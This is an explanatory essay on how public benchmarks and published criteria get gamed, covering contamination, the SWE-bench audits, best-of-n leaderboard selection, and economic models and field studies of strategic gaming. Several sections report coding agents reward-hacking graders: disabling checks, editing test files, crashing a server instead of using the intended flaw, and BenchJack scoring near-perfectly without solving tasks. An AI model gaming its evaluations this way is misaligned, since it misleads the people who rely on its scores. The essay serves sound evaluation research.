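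That is less reassuring when later training rewards the exploit. The documents in the Meta study described specific ways to defeat a testing program and condemned them all as misaligned. Models that had read the documents still learned to use these methods once a flawed grader rewarded them. Condemning an exploit therefore offers little protection if the text also explains how to use it. The case for secrecy is stronger for such details than for general discussion of what AI systems might do.

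Keeping details secret also has limits. Hu and colleagues at Meta chose their documents to imitate what a coding model might learn from technical documentation, which programmers need. Developers also can't fix a test if they don't know about its flaw, and researchers outside the large companies would lose access to the threat models they are trying to study.

Developers can also add text about good behaviour instead of withholding text about bad behaviour. This worked better than filtering in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Anthropic has found that training on such documents before fine-tuning on examples reduces agents' misaligned actions more than fine-tuning alone. But Jose and Stastny's documents were also meant to be protective, and the model trained on them learned to hack sooner and behaved worse afterwards.

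## What happens to a benchmark after it is published?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and once it is public, both developers and models can adapt to it. Suppose somebody publishes 500 letters from tax offices, the correct explanation of each, and a program that marks a model's explanations. A model's score can then rise in four ways. The letters and correct explanations may get into its training data. Its developer may train it on thousands of other official letters. The developer may test twenty versions and report only the best score. Or the model, working as an agent with access to the files, may tamper with the marking program.

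Of these, only training on other letters is likely to make the model better at explaining letters in general. Choosing among twenty versions helps users if the top scorer is better and not just lucky. Memorised answers help with those 500 letters and little else, and tampering doesn't help users.

### Answers that leak

Test items often end up in training data, which researchers call contamination, but the effect on scores varies. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination levels between 1% and 47% across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Contamination generally raised models' scores significantly on ARC, a set of school-level questions, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but made little difference on MMLU. It may have no effect when a model retains nothing from a question that appeared only once in its training data, or when the model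 could have answered correctly anyway.

Concentrated exposure has a much larger effect. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level. Rewording also defeats the simplest check, which looks for strings of words shared by the training data and the test, so some developers compare meanings too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items in this way. But that check covers only the tasks added for the paper, and a model may already have been trained on the test items.

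A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when the company Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. But in Scale AI's study, *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), the fall was in accuracy on only the questions whose answers search agents had found on Hugging Face, about 3% of those in three benchmarks. If accuracy on these questions fell by 15 percentage points, the overall score would drop by less than half a point. That is small, though according to the study a one-point change can alter the ranking on a very hard benchmark. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the inflation of scores on six public benchmarks at up to 4%.

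### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Contamination is easy to confuse with faulty tests, and the best-known coding benchmark of recent years had both problems. SWE-bench, published in 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code as it was before the fix, and its changes must pass tests that it doesn't see. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 published the 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies routinely quoted scores on it when they released new models.

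Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. The other 362 tasks may contain faults too, but probably at a lower rate, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to pass.

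Most of the faults lowered scores by making the tests reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail missing from the description, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. If all 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% would be close to the maximum.

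Contamination raises scores, sometimes by helping models pass faulty tests. A model that has memorised the original fix can supply a function name that the test requires but the description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the release in which the project had introduced it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as scores had risen over the previous six months. However, OpenAI doesn't show that memorisation explains all 31, and earlier models may also have solved some of them.

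OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to see what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This proves contamination, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected or how much scores rose as a result. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a possible strategic motive, since contamination can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, though OpenAI found contamination in its own models too.

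OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement. It covers four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had found some contamination in it, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. Within eight months the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

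In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which were reviewed by AI agents supervised by a researcher and then, separately, by five engineers per task. The agents judged 27.4% of the benchmark broken and the engineers 34.1%, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The main faults were overly strict tests, descriptions that omitted requirements or misled the model, and tests lax enough to pass incomplete work. Lax tests were the most common problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

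These figures imply that models were passing many broken tasks. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have got at least 8 to 14 points from them, even if it passed every sound task. Lax tests could account for some of those points. The rest might come from lucky guesses about unstated requirements, from memory, or from tasks that were unfair but still possible. It is impossible to tell from the score alone which explanations apply. A new, uncontaminated benchmark could have the same faults.

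### Training for the type of task

A developer can prepare a model for a test without training it on any of the test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task, which they don't regard as cheating. Examples include adding question-and-answer material to pretraining, or choosing the mix of training text by its effect on benchmark scores.

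To measure the effect, they compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, when developers' reports had begun to mention such practices. They then fitted the formula

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\ \log C-c_e)+\theta N+r.$$

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation used to pretrain it, and r is the score from guessing. The constant $c_e$ is the point below which models only guess, and α is how fast accuracy rises beyond it. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

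Next, the researchers gave every model the same extra training. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare the models for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare them for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between them was small and not statistically significant. As a check, the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models. This produced a gap much like the one between old and new models, and the gap disappeared after they trained both groups further.

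Contamination doesn't explain the result well. Newer models had no apparent advantage on ARC and HellaSwag in their usual form, but one appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple-choice items in the style of MMLU. If the newer models had simply memorised the questions, they would probably have had an advantage in the usual form too.

This kind of training on mathematics problems makes a model better at solving them, which is what users of such a model want. The improvement on MMLU may be less useful. Some older models went from chance level to clearly above it after seeing questions from other tests, which probably taught them more about answering multiple-choice questions than about law or medicine. In both cases, the higher score is not reliable evidence of better general ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same practice before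 comparing them, but this takes computing power and suitable data, and outsiders may have no access to the data a company used. Their figures cover only models from 2024 and earlier.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers and has no fixed questions to leak. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data from two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

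Submitting several models and keeping the highest score is best-of-n selection with people as the judges, and the highest score is partly luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that error, the highest of 27 scores for identical models would be about 22 points too high on average. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in how much users liked them.

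The study's simulations are less reliable. In one passage, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points to the best score, but in another, testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, because the best of 20 versions scores at least as high, on average, as the best of 10.

The leaderboard's operators rejected the accusation of unfairness. They replied that every company was free to submit more models, and that a company that tests more versions isn't treating one that tests fewer unfairly. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't try. The reply has some merit, because a version that users prefer is better by the Arena's own standard. But it doesn't address the part of the score that is due to luck. The operators could remove that part by rating a released model only on votes cast after its release.

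Most of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and the programmer Simon Willison pointed it out to his readers, though he agreed that the practice looked like a classic case of gaming. The study also found that companies could use the Arena's data to improve their models' results on ArenaHard, a related test set. Models trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, while those trained on a mix containing 70% Arena data won 49.9%. This is another case of training for a type of task, and it had limited benefit on other tasks.

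### Why reused tests have sometimes held up

In theory, repeated use of a test should make it less reliable even if nobody sees the answers. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use among the ways information about a test can reach a model, since each reported score reveals a little about the hidden answers. But two large studies of older machine-learning tests found much less damage than researchers had feared.

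For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new photographs was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, which the researchers attributed to slightly harder photographs rather than to overfitting. If years of tuning had only fitted models to the old photographs, the most recent models should have lost the most. Instead, models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, and their lead was larger there.

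Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. During a contest, competitors see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking depends on another part that the organisers use once. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, even though competitors had submitted many entries.

The size of the tests explains part of this. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 photographs, so the score of a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. If a thousand equally good models made independent errors, the highest score would be only about 0.6 points too high. In practice, models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect further. On a benchmark of 500 tasks with a success rate of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points. With independent errors, the highest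 score among ten equally good models would be nearly 3 points too high, and among a thousand, nearly 6.

The reassurance from image classifiers applies only partly to language models, because it holds only when a test is large and developers adapt their models to it through scores alone. A language model may have read the test questions, whereas the image classifiers learned from a separate set of training photographs. The classifiers also could not look up labels online or edit the program that scored them. Model rankings held up well on ImageNet, but they changed considerably on MMLU and GSM8K once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same practice.

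### Agents that exploit the scoring code

A published scoring program can be attacked like any other software. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for ways to score without doing the work. They applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks, including both versions of SWE-bench, and it got near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. The most important weaknesses were environments shared by the agent and the scoring program, and scoring programs that relied on results the agent could alter.

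Repairs lasted only on benchmarks with a sound basic design. A coding agent patched each benchmark and nearly always stopped the original attack, but on most of them BenchJack then found another. On four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of vulnerable tasks from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two, though a stronger attacker might still succeed. (The paper says that OpenAI's February audit found tests which accept wrong solutions. The audit's main finding was the opposite, that tests reject correct ones.)

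BenchJack was built to cheat, so its results show what cheating can achieve, not how much of a published score comes from cheating. To measure that share, evaluators have to read records of ordinary runs. Hamin and Edelman (2025) describe such a review at CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models. They distinguish solution contamination, in which an agent obtains the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. The rates they report are lower bounds on the share of all runs that succeeded by cheating.

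| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the web for solutions to hacking puzzles | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

On CVE-Bench, agents were supposed to exploit a known security flaw, and one proof of success was that the target server stopped responding. GPT-4o instead sent endless random data until the server was overwhelmed. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the scoring of those tasks was more to blame than any one model's tendencies. CAISI also saw many failed attempts, such as guessing a puzzle's secret string or editing test files that the scoring system later restored.

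These rates are far below the 30% or more that METR's figures imply for o3 on RE-Bench, but they come from other tasks, mostly older models, and a review that could miss cases. Better design can lower them further. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, which the models exploited at rates from 0% to 13.9%. Simple measures, such as putting the scoring program's files out of the agent's reach, eliminated most of this exploitation, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

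### Held-back and refreshed tests

The obvious response is to keep the test secret. OpenAI recommends privately written benchmarks such as GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. It acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources.

Angulo and colleagues argue that secrecy prevents only one of the five ways information about the answers can reach a model, the direct copying of test items. A private medical benchmark built from published case reports is still compromised if those reports are in the model's training data. A question about which gene causes a disease stops testing prediction once the training data includes the discovery. New word problems may follow such a familiar pattern that the model can solve them without real reasoning, which evaluators can check by changing the names and numbers. Finally, an agent may obtain the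 answers during the test. Secrecy also doesn't fix a weak scoring program. CAISI found its highest rate of cheating on an unpublished version of CVE-Bench that included private tasks.

It can also be hard to keep test questions secret. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator normally has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that companies serving their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive, whereas developers whose models run elsewhere can request only 20% of the data.

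The main drawback of keeping a test private is that outsiders can't check it. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading the descriptions, tests and original fixes, and its audit of SWE-bench Pro covered only the public tasks. If a private test rejected correct answers at the same rate, only its owner could discover this, and the owner might also be selling one of the models. Evaluators could at least publish how they ran a test, but few do so fully. When Angulo and colleagues had 41 documents checked, 13% reported how much effort and computing power went into getting the model's best performance, and none covered all five routes. These figures are approximate because the two checkers often disagreed.

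Another approach is to keep replacing the questions. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automatically builds questions from facts that changed after a model's training data ends, and compares the model's performance on these with its performance on older facts. The method and past questions can then be published for outsiders to inspect. But the next model's training data may include those questions or the facts behind them, and a model that can search the web may find the facts anyway. Scores from different editions are also hard to compare. Recht and colleagues carefully copied ImageNet's original procedure and still produced a harder test, so a lower score on a refreshed benchmark doesn't prove that the earlier score was inflated.

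## When does publishing the criteria make gaming worse, and when does it help?

Lenders, schools and welfare agencies had to decide whether to publish their criteria before the owners of AI benchmarks did. Economists and computer scientists have modelled how people respond to a rule they know, and two field studies document actual responses.

### A rule that everyone can see

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game with two players. The Jury announces a rule f that accepts or rejects people according to their features. The Contestant, who starts with features x, can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, the Contestant chooses the x′ that maximises

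$$f(x')-c(x,x').$$

The Jury wants to sort people by their original features, so it has to choose a rule that still works after they respond.

Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose honest score is at least 60. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and each extra point costs c = 0.1, perhaps in fees for advice on how to look creditworthy. Applicants will then pay for up to 1/c = 10 extra points. If the lender announces a cut-off of 60, everyone with an honest score of 50 or more gets a loan. If it announces 70 instead, applicants with honest scores from 60 up to 70 pay to reach the cut-off, while those below 60 don't, because the extra points would cost more than the loan is worth to them. The lender then approves the same people it would if nobody gamed the score.

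The applicants bear the cost of this solution. Someone with an honest score of 65 spends 0.5 to get a loan that the lender wanted to give them anyway, and someone with an honest score of 60 spends the loan's whole value. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) note that a company might accept such waste, but a government concerned with people's welfare would not.

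The correction is also easy only because there is one score. For rules with many features, Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods only for certain kinds of cost function. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that, in general, no fast algorithm can find even a rule that small changes wouldn't improve, unless a widely held assumption about computation is false.

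### When some people can game more easily

Raising the cut-off works if everyone faces the same costs. But suppose each extra point costs half the applicants 0.05 and the other half 0.2, so the first group can gain up to 20 points and the second only 5. The lender can't tell the two groups apart. If honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, the lender makes these mistakes, as shares of all applicants.

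| Announced cut-off | Wrongly approved | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 65 | 7.5% | 0% |
| 70 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 80 | 0% | 7.5% |

No cut-off brings the total below 7.5%. With a cut-off of 70, the lender approves a skilled gamer whose honest score is 52 and rejects an unskilled one whose honest score is 63. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call this "muddled information" in a 2019 paper of that name. As Björkegren and colleagues summarise it, unobservable differences in how easily people can game the criteria weaken the link between behaviour and merit, so the market has less information.

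Gaming can also make a score more informative if the people who are better at it tend to have more of the quality the designer wants. An employer looking for programmers might welcome a tedious online form that a programmer can complete with a short script. Björkegren and colleagues show in a simulation that manipulation improves decisions in such cases, even when the decision rule doesn't account for it.

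Where gaming ability is unrelated to merit, a designer can reduce the damage by giving the score less weight. Suppose an agency pays people in proportion to a measure, with weight β. The honest measure equals what each person deserves and has variance 1. People raise their measure by β times their gaming ability, which also has variance 1 and is unrelated to what they deserve. After a constant has removed the average error, the mean squared error of the payments is

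$$(1-\beta)^2+\beta^4.$$

Giving the measure full weight (β = 1) produces an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the measure and paying everyone the same. The best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29.

The agency has to commit to that weight. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, a weight of 0.74 would predict merit best, so the agency would be tempted to switch to it, and people would then game more. In their lecture slides *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik suggest that a search engine or a government can commit to the flatter rule. Competing lenders can't, because the market settles on whatever weight predicts best after people have responded. In the example, that weight is 0.68, with an error of 0.32.

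### Gaming and improvement

The discussion so far has assumed that people can change only their scores. But a known rule can also lead them to get better at what it measures, as when an exam gives pupils a reason to study as well as a reason to cheat.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can get people to put effort into the intended activity. If people can score higher by moving effort from that activity to another, no way of rewarding the score will produce the intended effort. For example, a developer might have a month to prepare a model for a public benchmark of letters from the tax office. Spending the month teaching the model tax law would raise its score by 2 points, while spending it on phrases that the marking program checks for would raise it by 3. A developer who cares only about the score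 will work on the phrases, and a bigger prize strengthens the incentive to do so.

A second measure can change the developer's choice. Suppose accountants also mark the explanations, and the month on tax law adds 2 points to their marks while the month on phrases adds nothing. Teaching tax law then raises the overall score more, as long as the accountants' marks carry more than a third of the total weight. Publishing the criteria helps here because the accountants' marks can change the developer's choice only if the developer knows about them.

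In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, people may gain nothing from the intended effort except the reward. This is pessimistic for a developer with paying customers, who might complain about an AI model that used the right phrases but got the tax law wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that people understand what their effort will achieve. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead allows people to be unsure both of the rule and of how one feature affects another. Publishing the rule reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. For example, a borrower may know that a lender rewards stable finances without knowing how to achieve them.

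### The case for keeping people guessing

Edward Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) analyses exams that can test only part of a subject. Suppose a course has 100 topics, the exam covers 10, and knowing an examined topic is worth 1 unit of effort to the pupil. A pupil who knows the list will learn only those 10 topics, provided that each takes less than 1 unit to learn. If the list is secret, each topic has a one in ten chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 0.1 units. A pupil who needs 0.05 units per topic therefore learns all 100. But a pupil who needs 0.5 units per topic learns none, and would have learned 10 if the list had been announced.

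Lazear compares announcing what a test will cover to announcing where police will watch for speeding. If police are scarce, announcing their positions at least slows drivers on those roads. Keeping the positions secret slows drivers everywhere when police are plentiful or fines are high. Secrecy therefore works best when the incentive is strong enough to make students learn the whole subject, even though any given part may not be tested.

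Uncertainty about the criteria can also lead people to balance their effort between tasks. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer study a worker who has two tasks and privately knows which is easier. If the pay formula is published, the worker may concentrate on the easier task. If the employer hides how much each task will count, a cautious worker does some of both as insurance. Hiding the formula also exposes the worker to more risk, but it is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker strongly dislikes risk.

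This protection depends on people disliking risk. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of their paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight point out that someone who cares only about the average payoff games just as much under uncertainty, if their beliefs about the formula are right on average. A company that can test many versions of a model and discard the failures may be close to this position.

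### What secrecy costs

Hiding a rule can make its decisions worse even if nobody discovers it. The lender's cut-off of 70 sorted applicants correctly because they knew what score to aim for. Suppose the lender hides the cut-off and applicants guess 65. Those with honest scores from 60 to 70 deserve loans, but none of them raises their score to 70, so the lender rejects them all. If they guess 75, those with honest scores of 65 or more get loans, but those between 60 and 65 think reaching 75 isn't worth it and give up.

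Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error the "price of opacity". They compare published and hidden versions of rules designed to withstand gaming, and give a sufficient condition for the hidden version to make more errors. When that condition holds, they recommend transparency. A lender could avoid the extra error by hiding the original cut-off of 60 instead, but only while applicants can't work it out.

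Some people will try to work out criteria that aren't published. Björkegren and colleagues recount a press report about a lender that used phone records to approve loans. A fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study which patterns of use won approval, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Enforcement can also reveal a rule. They cite a study in which Chilean fish vendors learned from tighter enforcement of a sales ban how to get round it more effectively.

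When a rule leaks to only some people, unequal knowledge makes the score less reliable, just as unequal ability to game it does. An applicant with a friend at the lender knows how far to raise their score, while an equally deserving applicant without one doesn't. Secrecy also makes it hard for rejected applicants to challenge a mistake. The European Union's data-protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, so a lender there may not be allowed to keep all its criteria secret.

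### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s the Colombian government began giving each family a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Municipal officials interviewed families about their housing, utilities, education and income, and a program supplied by the central government calculated the score. In towns and cities, a score of 47 or less qualified a family for subsidised health insurance.

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million urban residents interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before then, there was no clear jump in the number of people at the eligibility cut-off of 47. From 1998, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

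Camacho and Conover also looked for groups of families with almost identical answers in the same municipality and month. They flagged about 415,000 people, or 2.3% of the records. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of those in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever manipulated the scores had usually changed the answers to produce a low one.

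The gap at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, which fits the idea that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. There was also suggestive evidence that the gap was smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations. Other explanations had little support. Household surveys that had no bearing on benefits showed no gap at 47, and the share of interviews in poor neighbourhoods hardly changed.

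The timing is strong evidence that knowing the formula mattered, but every municipality learned it at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Residents were also becoming aware that they needed a low score, which would have increased demand for low scores. Before that, many had believed that an interview was enough to qualify. Local politicians who didn't know the formula had still acted strategically, by holding extra interviews before elections.

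The disclosure went to the officials who controlled the answers, so the study can't show what would have happened if every resident had received the formula and could have checked other people's scores. Better checks on the answers are another remedy. According to Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights organisation, the fourth version of the system has a new formula and compares people's answers with 34 public and private databases.

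### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues ran the scoring system themselves, so they could vary what people knew about it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use, including how often they called or texted. The app imitated those of Kenyan lenders, but financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid people according to a predicted characteristic, such as income or intelligence.

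To measure how easily people could change each habit, the researchers first recorded ordinary behaviour, then paid people to change one habit at a time, for instance by offering 3 shillings for each text sent. They estimate that the same incentive changes the number of texts people send about 14 times as much as the number of calls they make. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their habits as those at the 10th.

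In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic. The researchers randomly assigned some participants an ordinary prediction rule and others a "strategy-robust" rule, which extends the flatter weighting described above to several behaviours at once. The strategy-robust rule for income, for example, kept most of the weight on calls made but cut the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters. The researchers also randomly chose whether participants knew only the characteristic or saw the whole formula. Those who saw the formula got it in everyday language, with sliders for working out what different habits would earn (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix).

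The table shows the typical error in the payments, as a root mean square over all the characteristics.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised the error by 23%. If an agency switched to the robust rule when it disclosed the formula, its error would be 9.3% higher than with the hidden ordinary rule, or 11% higher than with the hidden robust rule. The robust rule's advantage under disclosure is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02).

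The hidden condition helps separate the effect of disclosing a goal from that of disclosing how it is checked. All the participants knew the goal, for example to look like a high earner. Those who knew only the goal often changed their habits in the wrong direction, and the ordinary rule's error was only 3% higher than in the weeks without incentives, a difference that could be chance. Disclosing the formula caused most of the increase in error. But participants had no quick way to become richer, so the experiment doesn't show whether disclosing a goal can encourage real improvement.

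The effect varied a good deal between targets. For income alone, disclosing the ordinary rule raised the error by less than 4%, from $3.55 to $3.68, with at most 90 weekly observations in each group. Some of the other targets were measures of phone use, such as how many texts a person had sent in an earlier week, and rules for predicting those may be easier to game. The income rules also had little accuracy to lose, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income.

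The researchers never gave anyone a hidden challenge after that person had seen the formula for the same characteristic, so they compared disclosure with a secret that had no time to leak. With a real lender, borrowers would have months to share what they had learned, so hiding the formula would probably protect it less well. Borrowers would also have more to gain, and more time to find new ways of gaming a published formula. These effects work in opposite directions, so the 23% may be too high or too low for other settings.

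### Conditions for harm

In both countries, the harm came from easy changes that didn't affect what the criteria were meant to measure. An official could enter different answers without making a family any poorer, and a participant could send fewer texts without earning more. Some people in each country could also make these changes more easily than others. In a public ranking of AI models, a trick that helped every developer equally would inflate the scores without changing the order, but one that favoured developers who can afford to test more versions would change the order, and adjusting the pass mark could not restore it.

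The harm from publishing a rule also depends on whether the designer adapts it first. The robust rule in Kenya required estimates of how easily people could change each behaviour. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, chosen to show how badly ordinary methods can fail, the squared error after gaming was 3,961 for the ordinary rule and 1.9 for the robust one. The robust rule's error rose to 10.8 when the designer thought gaming was twice as hard as it was and ignored links between behaviours, so even a rough estimate was far better than none. Developers can collect similar information by trying to game a benchmark or rubric before releasing it.

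If the designer can't make gaming harder or stop the criteria from rewarding it, secrecy is most useful when people take the test too few times to learn from their results. When an AI benchmark returns a score for every submission, developers can soon learn from the scores, even if the questions are private. Where the easiest way to raise the score is to do the intended work, hiding the criteria mainly deprives people of guidance.

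## What happens to a trading signal once everyone knows it?

Financial economists have published more than 200 rules for predicting which shares will do better than others, and any investor can read and follow them. Each rule rests on a return predictor, a fact about a company that has tended to precede high or low returns on its shares. For example, shares in companies that issue many new shares have tended to earn lower returns afterwards than shares in companies that issue few.

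To measure a predictor, researchers rank companies by it each month and calculate what an investor would have earned by buying the fifth that should do best and selling short the fifth that should do worst. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes a profit if the price falls. Suppose the whole market drops, and the shares the investor bought lose 4.5% while those sold short lose 5.5%. The investor still gains the difference of 1%, which economists call the long-short return.

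If the return comes from a mistake in prices, trading on it removes the mistake. Imagine a share that costs $100 today and will reach $101 in a month, once slower investors have absorbed some good news. Traders who know the predictor buy at once, which pushes the price to $100.60. Anyone who buys after them can earn only $0.40 when the share reaches $101. Traders keep buying until the remaining gain barely covers the cost and risk of the trade. As the economist David McLean told Fortune (2012), such trading "impacts prices, bringing them more in line with fundamental values", and so makes the strategy less profitable.

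If a predictor picks out risky companies, its return may also be payment for bearing the risk, and investors will still want that payment after they have read the research. If the pattern was luck, it should disappear as soon as the researchers' data end, whether or not anyone publishes it.

### Returns before and after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) used these differences to separate the explanations, following 97 predictors from 80 published studies through three periods. The first was the original study's sample, which averaged 27 years. The second ran from the end of the sample to publication, nearly five years on average, and the third from publication to 2013 at the latest. Compared with the first period, returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third. The table applies these percentages to a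 predictor that earned 1.00% a month in its sample.

| Period | Monthly return | Monthly gain on $1 million bought and $1 million sold short |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 1.00% | $10,000 |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.74% | $7,400 |
| After publication | 0.42% | $4,200 |

McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that luck and other statistical errors could explain, because some investors had probably read drafts and begun to trade before the study appeared in a journal. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publication, and for the same reason they regard this as a minimum.

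The percentages are rough estimates from a regression, with standard errors of about 13 percentage points for the first drop and 15 for the second. Simple averages of the monthly returns (0.58%, 0.40% and 0.26%) give drops of 31% and 55%, which leaves 24 points attributable to publication. In McLean and Pontiff's May 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, the drops were much smaller, at about 10% and 35%, but they still differed by 25 points.

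The fall was also gradual. In the first year after the sample ended, monthly returns were about as high as before. They then dropped by more than 0.2 percentage points, and in the third and fourth years after publication they were more than 0.4 points below their original level. McLean and Pontiff warn that estimates for single years are noisy, but the delay is easier to explain if investors learned gradually than if the original returns were due to luck.

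### Signs that investors were trading on the research

If investors act on published predictors, their trades should affect trading volume and short selling as well as lowering returns. McLean and Pontiff found that trading volume in the relevant shares was about 19% higher after publication, adjusting for the general growth of trading. Short sellers borrowed a larger fraction of the outstanding shares of companies with low predicted returns than of those with high predicted returns, and this gap grew from 0.14 percentage points in the original samples to 0.46 after publication. The comparison does not adjust for the growth of short selling over the same decades, which could have widened the gap by itself.

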